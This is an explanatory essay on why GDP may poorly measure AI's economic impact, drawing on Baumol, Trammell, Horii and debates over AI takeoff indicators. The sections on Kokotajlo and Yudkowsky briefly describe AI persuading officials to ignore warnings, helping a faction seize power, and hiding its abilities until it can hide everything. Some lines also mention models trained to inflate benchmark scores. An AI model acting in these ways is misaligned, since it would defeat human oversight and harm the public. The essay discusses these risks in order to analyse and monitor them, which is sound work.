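In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did when it was written, while factories keep getting more productive. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay to keep them from leaving for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people still want concerts, a growing share of spending goes to them, and economic growth slows towards the rate of the slowest sectors. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

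Imagine that AI services make up 20 per cent of spending and their output doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, each doubling of AI output relative to everything else halves relative spending on it:

| Year | AI output | AI's share of spending | Real growth over the next year, at opening prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 21.6% |
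| 1 | 2 | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Growth in the first year is (0.20 × 100) + (0.80 × 2), or 21.6 per cent. (Chain-weighted growth would be about 15 per cent, because AI's share falls during the year.) Once AI's share is 1 per cent, the same calculation gives only 3 per cent, even though AI output is still doubling. However long the doubling continues, GDP can never be more than 25 per cent larger than if AI output had grown by 2 per cent a year like everything else.

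Most of that gain comes early, which is why Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that rapid automation could cause a short surge in growth even if substantial bottlenecks remain. If the elasticity were 2 instead, AI's share would rise with every doubling, and growth would approach 100 per cent a year.

### Do powerful technologies disappear from GDP?

Adair Turner (2025), a former chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, makes a related argument in *AI Will Not Supercharge GDP Growth*: "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." Smartphones came to have thousands of times the processing power of the biggest computers of the 1960s, yet telecommunications' share of GDP hardly changed. The price of a drug falls towards its production cost once the patent expires, so Turner says that if automated factories were making a drug by 2070 that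 gave everyone 100 years of perfect health, it would count for almost nothing in global GDP.

That is true of spending on the drug, but not necessarily of its contribution to real growth. Suppose people keep spending 2 per cent of their budgets on the drug while its price falls by 90 per cent and the number of users rises tenfold. The increase in use adds about 4.7 per cent to chain-weighted GDP. If the drug later becomes free, its share of spending falls to zero, but the earlier gain stays in the figures. Turner's claim is more accurate for a drug that is almost free from the day it goes on sale, or for the years after everyone already has it.

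Turner also expects much of AI's output to go into contests where each side's effort offsets the other's. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to search every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage. This would hold down growth for a different reason, because the extra legal work would not help anyone produce more.

### When real GDP works well

Epoch AI researcher Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP has a deeper problem. Trammell starts with the conditions under which real GDP would work perfectly. Everyone would need to have the same preferences, and those preferences would have to be homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are, as long as relative prices stay the same.

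A number $U$ can then represent how well off people are, with $U$ doubling whenever they have twice as much of everything. Write $x_i$ for the quantity of good $i$, $g_i$ for its growth rate, $\sigma_i$ for its share of spending and $U_i$ for the benefit of one more unit. Real growth is:

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i g_i = \frac{\sum_i U_i x_i g_i}{\sum_j U_j x_j} = \frac{\sum_i U_i x_i g_i}{U} = g_U$$

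The second step holds because buyers adjust their spending until each good's price is proportional to the benefit of one more unit of it. The third holds because doubling every quantity doubles $U$. Real GDP therefore grows exactly as fast as $U$. Higher real GDP always means that people are better off, and the order in which goods become abundant does not affect the total.

The AI example above meets these conditions. Growth slows in that example because people gain less and less from additional AI, so GDP measures the slowdown correctly.

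In such an economy, better data could also address the usual complaints about GDP. For example, a perfect version of the GDP-B surveys would account for new goods, and statisticians could value better weather by asking what people would pay for it. But nobody has homothetic preferences. Someone who is starving spends almost their whole budget on basic food, while Elon Musk spends a tiny fraction of his. Trammell therefore argues that the quantity these surveys are meant to measure does not exist, so more precise surveys would not solve the problem.

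### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's main example, an economy at first produces only food, and output grows by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and once performances are common, their number grows by 1 per cent a year. There is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy either food or music in a day. Food output is the same with or without quartets, so the invention makes people better off.

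As food becomes abundant, people care less about having more of it, and spending shifts to music. The table uses one setting of Trammell's formula and assumes that people already have plenty of both:

| | Quartets' share of spending | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 0% | 5.0% |
| When people spend equally on both | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 years later | 73% | 2.1% |
| 50 years later | 87% | 1.5% |
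| 100 years later | 98% | 1.1% |

Over those 100 years, food output rises about 130-fold. Real GDP would rise just as much in a world without quartets, but with them it rises only about fivefold.

Trammell and Jones (2026) argue in *When GDP Misleads* that GDP can be lower even when production is higher. The world with quartets produces the same food and music as the world without them, plus the quartets, so it produces more by any ordinary standard, yet its GDP is lower. They conclude that GDP's defenders are not helped by their frequent reply that it measures production rather than welfare.

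### The same goods, a different GDP

Real GDP in this kind of economy is also path-dependent, meaning it depends on the route the economy took as well as on what it now produces. This is easy to calculate with the simpler preferences in Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, where every doubling of one good brings the same benefit, while each extra unit of another is worth as much as the last. If the first good is food and the second is concerts, food's share of spending is 1 ÷ (1 + concerts per person), in suitable units.

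Two countries start with the same amount of food and no concerts. One never has any. The other introduces concerts, builds up to nine per person, keeps them while food output rises 100-fold, and then gives them up:

| Change in real GDP | Country without concerts | Country that tries concerts |
|---|---|---|
| Concerts rise from 0 to 9 per person | | × 10 |
| Food output rises 100-fold | × 100 | × 1.6 |
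| Concerts fall from 9 to 0 per person | | ÷ 10 |
| **Total change** | **× 100** | **× 1.6** |

Both countries end up with 100 times as much food as they started with and nothing else, but real GDP in one is 63 times as high as in the other, because food accounted for all spending in one country during its boom and only a tenth in the other. Errors in the data do not cause this gap, and chaining the figures more often would not remove it.

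Going back to fixed prices would avoid path dependence but bring back the worse problem of valuing abundant goods at the prices they had when they were scarce. Trammell notes that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at the old prices would rise enormously, even though only people at the beach would get free orange juice.

### Slow growth after full automation

The usual argument about bottlenecks in production relies on some work that machines cannot do. Trammell's 2025 post describes an economy that automates everything and still ends up growing slowly. GDP initially grows by 2 per cent a year. A new technology then automates all existing production and also makes a new good possible, and growth rises to 30 per cent for 14 years as people buy more and more of the new good. After that, productivity in making the old good doubles every year, while productivity in making the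 new one stops improving. By then the old good receives only one dollar in every 67 that people spend, so growth is:

$$\frac{100\%}{67} \approx 1.5\%$$

Without the new good, growth at that stage would have been 100 per cent a year.

The new good doesn't have to stop improving. In the 2026 essay, Trammell describes a model in which every good eventually becomes free and people can have as much of it as they want. He compares this to books. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books instead.

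In the model, people spend their whole budget on goods that will become free within the next period. As a good approaches that point, its output grows faster and faster, but people spend less on it because they already have nearly all they want. Output of a good that is half a period from becoming free grows by about 290 per cent a period. When a good is a hundredth of a period away, its output grows about 7.5 times as fast, but people spend about 7.5 times less on it. Each good therefore contributes the same amount to GDP growth, which stays constant at 400 per cent a period. If a period lasted 200 years, that would be 2 per cent a year, even though one good after another was becoming infinitely abundant.

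Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. But he chose his formula to make the offsetting exact, so the model shows only that steady growth is possible under these conditions, not that it is likely.

### Horii's theory of steady growth

Horii (2023) reaches a similar result in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* by asking how growth can stay steady. Most growth models can explain steady growth only if the quantity, quality or variety of goods rises exponentially, which requires past research to help new research by exactly the right amount. Horii shows that measured growth can be steady without this exponential rise if new goods keep arriving, each good becomes cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people spend only a limited amount on very old goods.

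His simplest example is an economy that introduces one new drug every period. A drug costs 2 at first, 1 in the next period and nothing after that. People use one unit of it in the first period, two in the second and three from then on. At this period's prices:

| | Price now | Output last period | Output now |
|---|---|---|---|
| This period's new drug | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Last period's new drug | 1 | 1 | 2 |
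| Older drugs | 0 | 2 or 3 each | 3 each |
| **Total value at current prices** | | **1** | **4** |

Output grows by 300 per cent every period, even though people never use more than three units of any drug and the number of drugs rises by one at a time.

If researchers began introducing two drugs a period, growth would jump to 500 per cent for one period. It would then return to 300 per cent, because there would be twice as many new drugs but also twice as many recent ones to compare them with. If each period took five years instead of ten, 300 per cent growth would take half as long. Long-run growth therefore depends on how quickly goods go from expensive to free, while more inventions per period raise growth only temporarily.

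Horii's full model has the same feature. In its simplest version, long-run growth is:

$$g = \frac{\psi - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}\,\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which productivity improves when a good is new, $\psi$ measures how much past improvements help later ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of substitution between goods. The formula applies when $\psi$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. With Horii's illustrative values of 4 per cent, 0.9 and 0.8, growth is 2 per cent a year. Making research 10 per cent more productive raises growth only temporarily, because the number of new goods does not appear in the formula. If AI doubled $\beta$ to 8 per cent, growth would double to 4 per cent.

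GDP growth can understate or overstate how much better off people have become. Horii compares GDP with the sum of money that would have made someone in the past as well off as people are now, and finds that GDP tends to understate the gain. For some gains, no sum would have been enough. Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. But in a version of Horii's model where old goods become obsolete, measured growth can continue even if people are no better off.

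### Why GDP still tracks prosperity in the data

Countries with higher GDP per head tend to be better places to live, and people today are far better off than their ancestors. Trammell accepts both facts but thinks they are of little use in judging which possible future would be better.

He imagines a list of potential goods in which output of the first grows by 5 per cent a year, the second by 2.5 per cent, the third by 1.7 per cent, and so on. If people invent $n$ of these goods, growth eventually settles at $5/n$ per cent a year. A future with ten goods is better than one with two, but its economy grows by 0.5 per cent a year instead of 2.5.

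People living in that world would still think GDP was a good guide. At any given time, richer countries could afford more of the available goods. Recessions would reduce output and living standards together, and both would rise over the centuries. Statisticians can compare countries or decades, but they have no data on futures that did not happen.

Trammell gives two reasons why a future with more new goods might have slower GDP growth. Researchers would have to divide their efforts among more products, so each would improve more slowly. Companies also learn to make goods cheaply by making many of them, but they produce new goods in small quantities at first. For forecasts 20 years ahead or longer, he expects only a weak link between GDP growth and prosperity. He thinks that, of two possible futures, we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

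### The case for much faster growth

These examples show what could happen, but there are strong reasons to expect GDP to grow faster instead. GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of individual products, so it cannot be lower than the slowest of them. If robots could make everything, including more robots, output of every product could grow quickly, and GDP would then grow quickly too, even if spending moved from one product to another. Trammell notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold a year, so biology does not suggest a low limit on how fast machines could multiply, although natural resources would eventually impose a limit.

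In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) estimated a more than one-in-three chance that growth would reach 30 per cent a year if human-level AI arrived early enough in the century.

Another argument is that if machines did everything people would have done, but 100 times as fast, a thousand years of inventions would arrive in ten. In Horii's terms, goods would pass through the whole cycle faster, and measured growth would rise. Trammell calls this argument powerful too, but points out that some kinds of development may have to happen one step at a time.

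Many other new goods have raised growth. Semiconductor output, for instance, has grown much faster than output of live music. The invention of the string quartet slows growth in the example only because the number of performances grows more slowly than food output.

Most of the world is also far from having enough of what already exists. Raising everyone to the rich-country living standard in Russell's estimate would multiply world output by about 3.6 at purchasing power parity. Demand for things that comfortable Americans already buy could therefore absorb about five years of growth at 30 per cent a year.

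In the comments on Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel objected that the slowdown it describes comes from the assumed preferences and has little to do with automation. If people could already have made the new good at a high cost, spending would have shifted towards it without AI. On this view, past experience is a reasonable guide, and slow growth after full automation would imply something strange about what people want. Trammell replied that the technology behind full automation would probably also change which goods people can make, but said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation.

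His own odds are far from a prediction of slow growth. He gives a one in three chance that a good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, holds growth to no more than ten times today's rate. In the other two-thirds of cases machines automate everything that matters, and he sees a one in four chance that growth still peaks below that level:

$$\frac{1}{3} + \left(\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{3}\right) = \frac{1}{2}$$

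The remaining half is the chance that growth peaks at more than ten times today's rate, which for the world economy means more than about 30 per cent a year. His range is extremely wide, and even for full automation it includes growth slower than today's. The estimate is for the peak, whenever it comes, and he thinks regulation and slow adoption could delay it by two or three decades.

### What spending shares could reveal

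Most of this disagreement is about what people would buy if they became much richer, so spending data should help. Trammell cites research by James Bessen showing that the GDP shares of several important kinds of goods rose as the goods became more abundant, then fell as people came close to having enough. Computing's share of income in American business also rose and then fell.

Spending on AI has grown quickly even as its price has fallen, so AI's share of spending is still rising. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) offers one explanation, a model in which this share rises with AI's productivity for as long as AI is replacing workers, though more and more slowly. A fall in the share while AI output was still growing fast would be a sign of the Baumol effect.

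## Choosing indicators for the pace of AI-driven change

Technological progress can speed up without raising measured growth, so growth is a risky way to judge how far AI has come, though people still often use it. Several well-known definitions of fast and slow AI progress refer to world output, and some people argue that powerful AI must be years away because growth has not yet picked up.

### Tests based on world output

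AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. But as AI Impacts points out, the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are usually vague.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of AI takeoff speed that uses only output figures. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it takes about 23 years to double. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of 19 per cent a year for four years, several times the highest rate the world economy has ever reached.

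It might also give little warning. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that it is hard to draw a plausible picture in which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent. One reply to the post supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for people and that its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
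| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Year 5 is the first year in which output doubles. Output rises by 98 per cent over the previous four years, so this economy just misses Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, the takeoff would easily count as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would rise by only about 50 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Growth in year 1 still looks normal in the table, although the economy is four years from doubling in a single year.

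Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a simpler benchmark, "the world growing at 10%," in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking." He argued that if AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth should too, and most of the gains should go to the industries that use AI rather than to technology companies.

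Patel replied that 10 per cent growth would add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and asked why Microsoft was investing only $80 billion rather than $800 billion. Nadella answered that a company has to show it can turn past investment into sales before it invests more. He also expected firms to need time to change how they work.

Nadella's benchmark makes sense only for real growth, because inflation and currency movements also raise world output in dollars. He seems to have confused real and nominal growth, since he suggested that rich countries' 2 per cent growth would be about zero after inflation. The usual 2 per cent figure already excludes inflation.

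Output tests have several advantages. Governments publish the figures, and people who disagree about AI can agree in advance on which results would count. A company can't double world output the way it can train a model to do well on a benchmark. Accounting changes can distort one country's GDP, as they did Ireland's, but the distortions should largely cancel out in the world total. Output also covers every industry. AI can succeed in a laboratory demonstration without being put to use, but it raises output only if people use it.

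### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* makes the best-known case against these tests. He thinks forecasters who worry about AI risk should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. This could happen when a dangerous system finishes training, or even years earlier.

Kokotajlo's argument has three steps:

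1. Faster growth would be an effect of advances in AI, and it would follow them after a delay.
2. The point of no return would also be an effect of advances in AI, but perhaps of different ones and after a different delay.
3. The two would therefore arrive together only if both the abilities and the delays happened to match. Someone who relies on output as a warning needs to explain why they would.

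He gives several ways in which the point of no return could come before AI raises growth. To raise growth, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to build factories and products around it. A system that costs $1 million a day to run might be far too expensive for that but still able to guide a political faction to power. An AI system might only need to persuade officials to ignore a small group of researchers warning about it. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret and off the market.

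Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the same path as in antiquity, and growth did not really take off until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison. Maddison's figures also weaken it. They show growth speeding up after the year 1000 and again after 1500, so someone with good data in 1700 might have noticed a change.

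Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, at the same time, or years later, and he regards that uncertainty as enough to make output a poor guide.

### Replies to Kokotajlo

Christiano favors watching output because he expects a very capable AI to have a slightly less capable predecessor. He thinks even the predecessor would transform the economy, bringing almost as much growth and military power as its successor. Dangerous AI would then appear in a world that was already changing rapidly.

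Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, rejected this in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects world GDP to stay on trend until an AI system abruptly ends the world. He argues that a slightly worse technology often has a much smaller effect. For example, a nuclear reactor just below the threshold for a chain reaction behaves very differently from one just above it. He also thinks regulation would stop weaker AI from raising growth much. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

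Regulation slows some industries, but much cognitive work, such as writing software, needs no official approval. Yudkowsky's view would also be hard to defend if world output doubled in four years without a catastrophe.

Another reply to Kokotajlo is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before any catastrophe. He answers that raising growth noticeably might require automating about 30 per cent of the tasks people do, and that by then AI might also be able to cause a point of no return. Neither side has good evidence about which abilities will arrive first.

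Even so, normal growth is weak evidence of safety rather than no evidence. Suppose someone sees a 30 per cent chance that the point of no return is less than five years away. They think growth would already have picked up in 40 per cent of those cases, but in only 10 per cent of the others. If growth has not picked up, the chance falls to:

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{(0.30 \times 0.60) + (0.70 \times 0.90)} \approx 22 \text{ per cent}$$

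This person should worry a little less than before, but 22 per cent is still a large risk.

The events of 2026 support part of Kokotajlo's argument. AI models proved major conjectures that had long been open, yet measured economic growth stayed moderate. Even in the third quarter, the US economy grew at an annual rate of only 4.3 per cent. Someone judging AI's abilities by economic output alone would have missed a dramatic advance.

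But mathematics is a favourable case for this argument. Hardly anyone pays for a proof, so even a historic one adds little to GDP beyond the cost of the computing. The proofs are also too recent for any practical uses to have affected output. They show that AI's abilities can improve greatly without a matching rise in growth, but not that the abilities needed to take control from people will arrive before those that raise growth.

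### Share prices, electricity and computing

Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better indicator than world output. Share prices respond within seconds and reflect the profits investors expect years from now, but they can be badly wrong. An opinion article in the Gulf Times (2025) attributes about three-quarters of the 2025 rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to AI and technology companies, and notes that analysts were asking whether this was a bubble. Even accurate share prices would reflect expected profits rather than AI's abilities, and competition could keep profits low while AI improved quickly.

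Optimism is less likely to inflate figures for electricity use. Coyle and Poquiz recommend electricity use as an indicator of AI use because statisticians can measure it easily. They cite forecasts that American data centres' demand for power will grow by 7 to 18 per cent a year up to 2030. Demand would double in about ten years at the lower rate and in about four at the higher.

Figures for data centres' electricity use arrive quickly, but they are a weak measure of what the electricity achieves. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI data centres' spending on electricity doubled in 2025 while quality-adjusted AI output rose about 24-fold. Computing capacity accounts for better chips but not better algorithms. Electricity use and computing capacity would also rise if companies trained models that nobody used. Data centres serve customers abroad, so their electricity use can be a poor guide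 to how much AI the host country uses.

### Task tests and adoption surveys

Tests such as OpenAI's GDPval measure what AI can do more directly than GDP does. Researchers can run them within days of a model's release, so they should detect progress long before it affects output. But a high score does not mean that firms will use the model, and a test cannot register further progress once models get nearly everything right. Developers may also train models, deliberately or not, in ways that raise their scores more than they improve their useful work.

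Adoption surveys measure how many firms use AI. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys, which found that 20 per cent of firms were using or testing AI in 2023 and 19 per cent in 2024. In both, the rate was about 12 per cent in construction and 34 per cent in transport, storage and communication. These results do not show that adoption had stalled, because the surveys differ. In the first, 60 per cent of firms answered that AI was not applicable to them, compared with 51 per cent in the second.

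Most surveys record whether a firm uses AI but not how much. A company where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. Sales figures do not measure the extent of use either. Coyle and Poquiz cite 15.5 million paying subscribers to OpenAI's standard service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so only about 4 per cent of users were paying.

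### Real interest rates

Interest rates could in principle give a much earlier signal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that real interest rates, which exclude inflation, should rise as soon as investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In a standard model:

$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

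Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is expected growth in consumption per person and $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction. The number $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer.

If impatience is 1 per cent, $\gamma$ is 1 and expected growth is 2 per cent, the interest rate is 3 per cent. It rises to 11 per cent if people expect growth of 10 per cent, or if they expect growth of 2 per cent and an 8 per cent yearly chance of extinction. The rate alone therefore does not show which of the two people expect.

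Long-term interest rates should rise well before growth accelerates. If investors expect 20 years of normal growth followed by ten years of growth at 10 per cent, the 30-year rate should already be about 5.7 per cent, the average of 20 years at 3 per cent and ten years at 11 per cent.

Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next few decades or financial markets were badly underestimating it. Their later working paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develops the theory.

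Later evidence fits this approach poorly. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examined American bonds around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term interest rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means investors became less optimistic about growth or less worried about extinction after these releases, which seems an odd response to better AI.

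A better explanation may be that the model leaves out forces that push rates down. For instance, people who are unsure whether AI will take their jobs may save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that growth can take different forms. If AI brought an expensive cure for ageing, an extra dollar might be worth more in the future than now, and people would want to save for the cure.

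Two models by the economist Caleb Maresca give opposite results for the effect of AI on interest rates. In Maresca (2025), expectations of transformative AI push rates up well before any breakthrough. In his later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 per cent to over 20 per cent. If both results are possible, low interest rates are poor evidence that investors expect little from AI.

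### Trammell's alternatives

Trammell's examples show how GDP can mislead, but he doubts that any single number could replace it. He recommends using energy consumption to track how fast humanity is using up the universe's resources. He also suggests improving on an index he developed with Jones, which combines interest rates with the value of a statistical life, to track how well off people are.

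That value comes from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Dividing such a figure by the years a person has left gives a rough value for one year of life.

The value of a year of life tends to rise as people get richer, partly because each dollar matters less to them. Interest rates show how quickly dollars are losing their importance. In a simple version of the theory:

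$$\text{growth in well-being} \approx \text{growth in the value of a year of life} - (\text{interest rate} - \text{impatience})$$

Suppose the value of a year of life rises by 6 per cent in a year, the interest rate is 5 per cent and people discount future well-being by 1 per cent a year. An extra dollar then adds 4 per cent less to well-being than it did a year ago, so well-being has risen by about 2 per cent. Inflation raises both the value of a year of life and the interest rate, so it cancels out. The calculation therefore needs no deflator, and new goods pose no special difficulty.

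In practice, the index would be very imprecise. Nobody can observe impatience directly, and a 1-point error in estimating it changes the answer by one point. Estimates of what people would pay to avoid risks vary widely. Interest rates also respond to uncertainty and to fears of extinction, as they do in the models of AI. The idea is promising for comparing living standards over decades, but it could not show whether AI had made people better off last year.

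Trammell does allow GDP one role, as a guide to how fast the world seems to be changing. Real growth may be a reasonable guide to this if people pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

### Counting tasks and outcomes

Coyle and Poquiz think statisticians need to measure how work changes as well as what it produces. They compare AI with the steam engine. If input-output tables had existed during the Industrial Revolution, they would have recorded more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory system. To see that, statisticians would have had to count new factories and textile workers in towns.

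Job titles can hide a similar change now. Suppose a newspaper uses AI to draft routine articles and keeps a smaller staff to check and edit them. Official statistics would show fewer journalists, but they would not show that the remaining ones do different work. Coyle and Poquiz recommend asking workers which tasks they do, how long each takes and what technology they use.

They also want statistics on outcomes, especially in public services. If AI helps a hospital make fewer wrong diagnoses at the same cost, the hospital's measured output may not change, but a count of correct diagnoses would show the improvement. Processing time is another useful measure, because AI might cut the time to process a benefit claim from six weeks to two days without changing the number of claims.

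These statistics would show many things that GDP can't, but they would not add up to a single total. Governments would have to choose which outcomes to count, and hospitals or schools might concentrate on whatever was counted. Much of the best data also belongs to AI companies, which have a stake in what it shows. Coyle and Poquiz accept that statistical agencies would need secure ways to share data and rules that the public trusts.

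### Satellite accounts

Some of this information could go into satellite accounts, extra tables that statisticians publish alongside the main accounts. These tables can use different definitions without changing GDP. BEA's experimental statistics on the AI economy, announced in June 2026, and Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" have a similar purpose.

An AI satellite account for the toy economy at the start would bring together the 50 spent on chips, the 20 of home-made software, the law firm's purchases of 60 and the households' subscriptions of 30. It would show who was buying AI and how fast their spending was growing. But like the tables in the steam-engine example, it would not show whether the law firm had merely bought a faster way to draft letters or had reorganised all its work.

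Accounts for unpaid work at home need different changes. Coyle and Poquiz point out that existing household satellite accounts rely mainly on the value of people's labour. If a family spends ten hours a week cleaning and a cleaner would charge $20 an hour, the work counts as $200. If a robot takes over, an account based only on human hours would record a fall to zero, even though the house is just as clean. Statisticians would have to count the robot's work as well.

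### Which indicator for which question

The table below matches common questions about AI to the indicators that suit them best. For loss of control, it draws on Kokotajlo's suggestion to track smaller warning failures, awareness of the risk, and the number of different developers and systems at the frontier. Even direct tests for loss of control could fail. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system able to hide most but not all of its actions would have a reason to behave well until it could hide everything.

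| Question | Most useful indicators | How soon they respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are living standards rising? | Consumption per person, health outcomes and time use; over decades, Trammell and Jones's index | A year or more | No agreed way to combine them |
| How much income can governments tax? | GDP and gross domestic income in money terms, with the labour share | One to three months, with later revisions | Multinational companies can move profits between countries |
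| Is demand for human labour falling? | Employment, hours, wages and surveys of tasks | Months for jobs and pay, longer for tasks | A recession can look like automation |
| How fast is the technology improving? | Tests of whole tasks, and the price of a fixed level of performance | Days to months | High scores need not lead to widespread use |
| Are people close to losing control of AI? | Tests for dangerous abilities and concealment, records of AI failures, and the spread of capabilities among developers | Days to months, if there is any warning | A capable system might hide what it can do |
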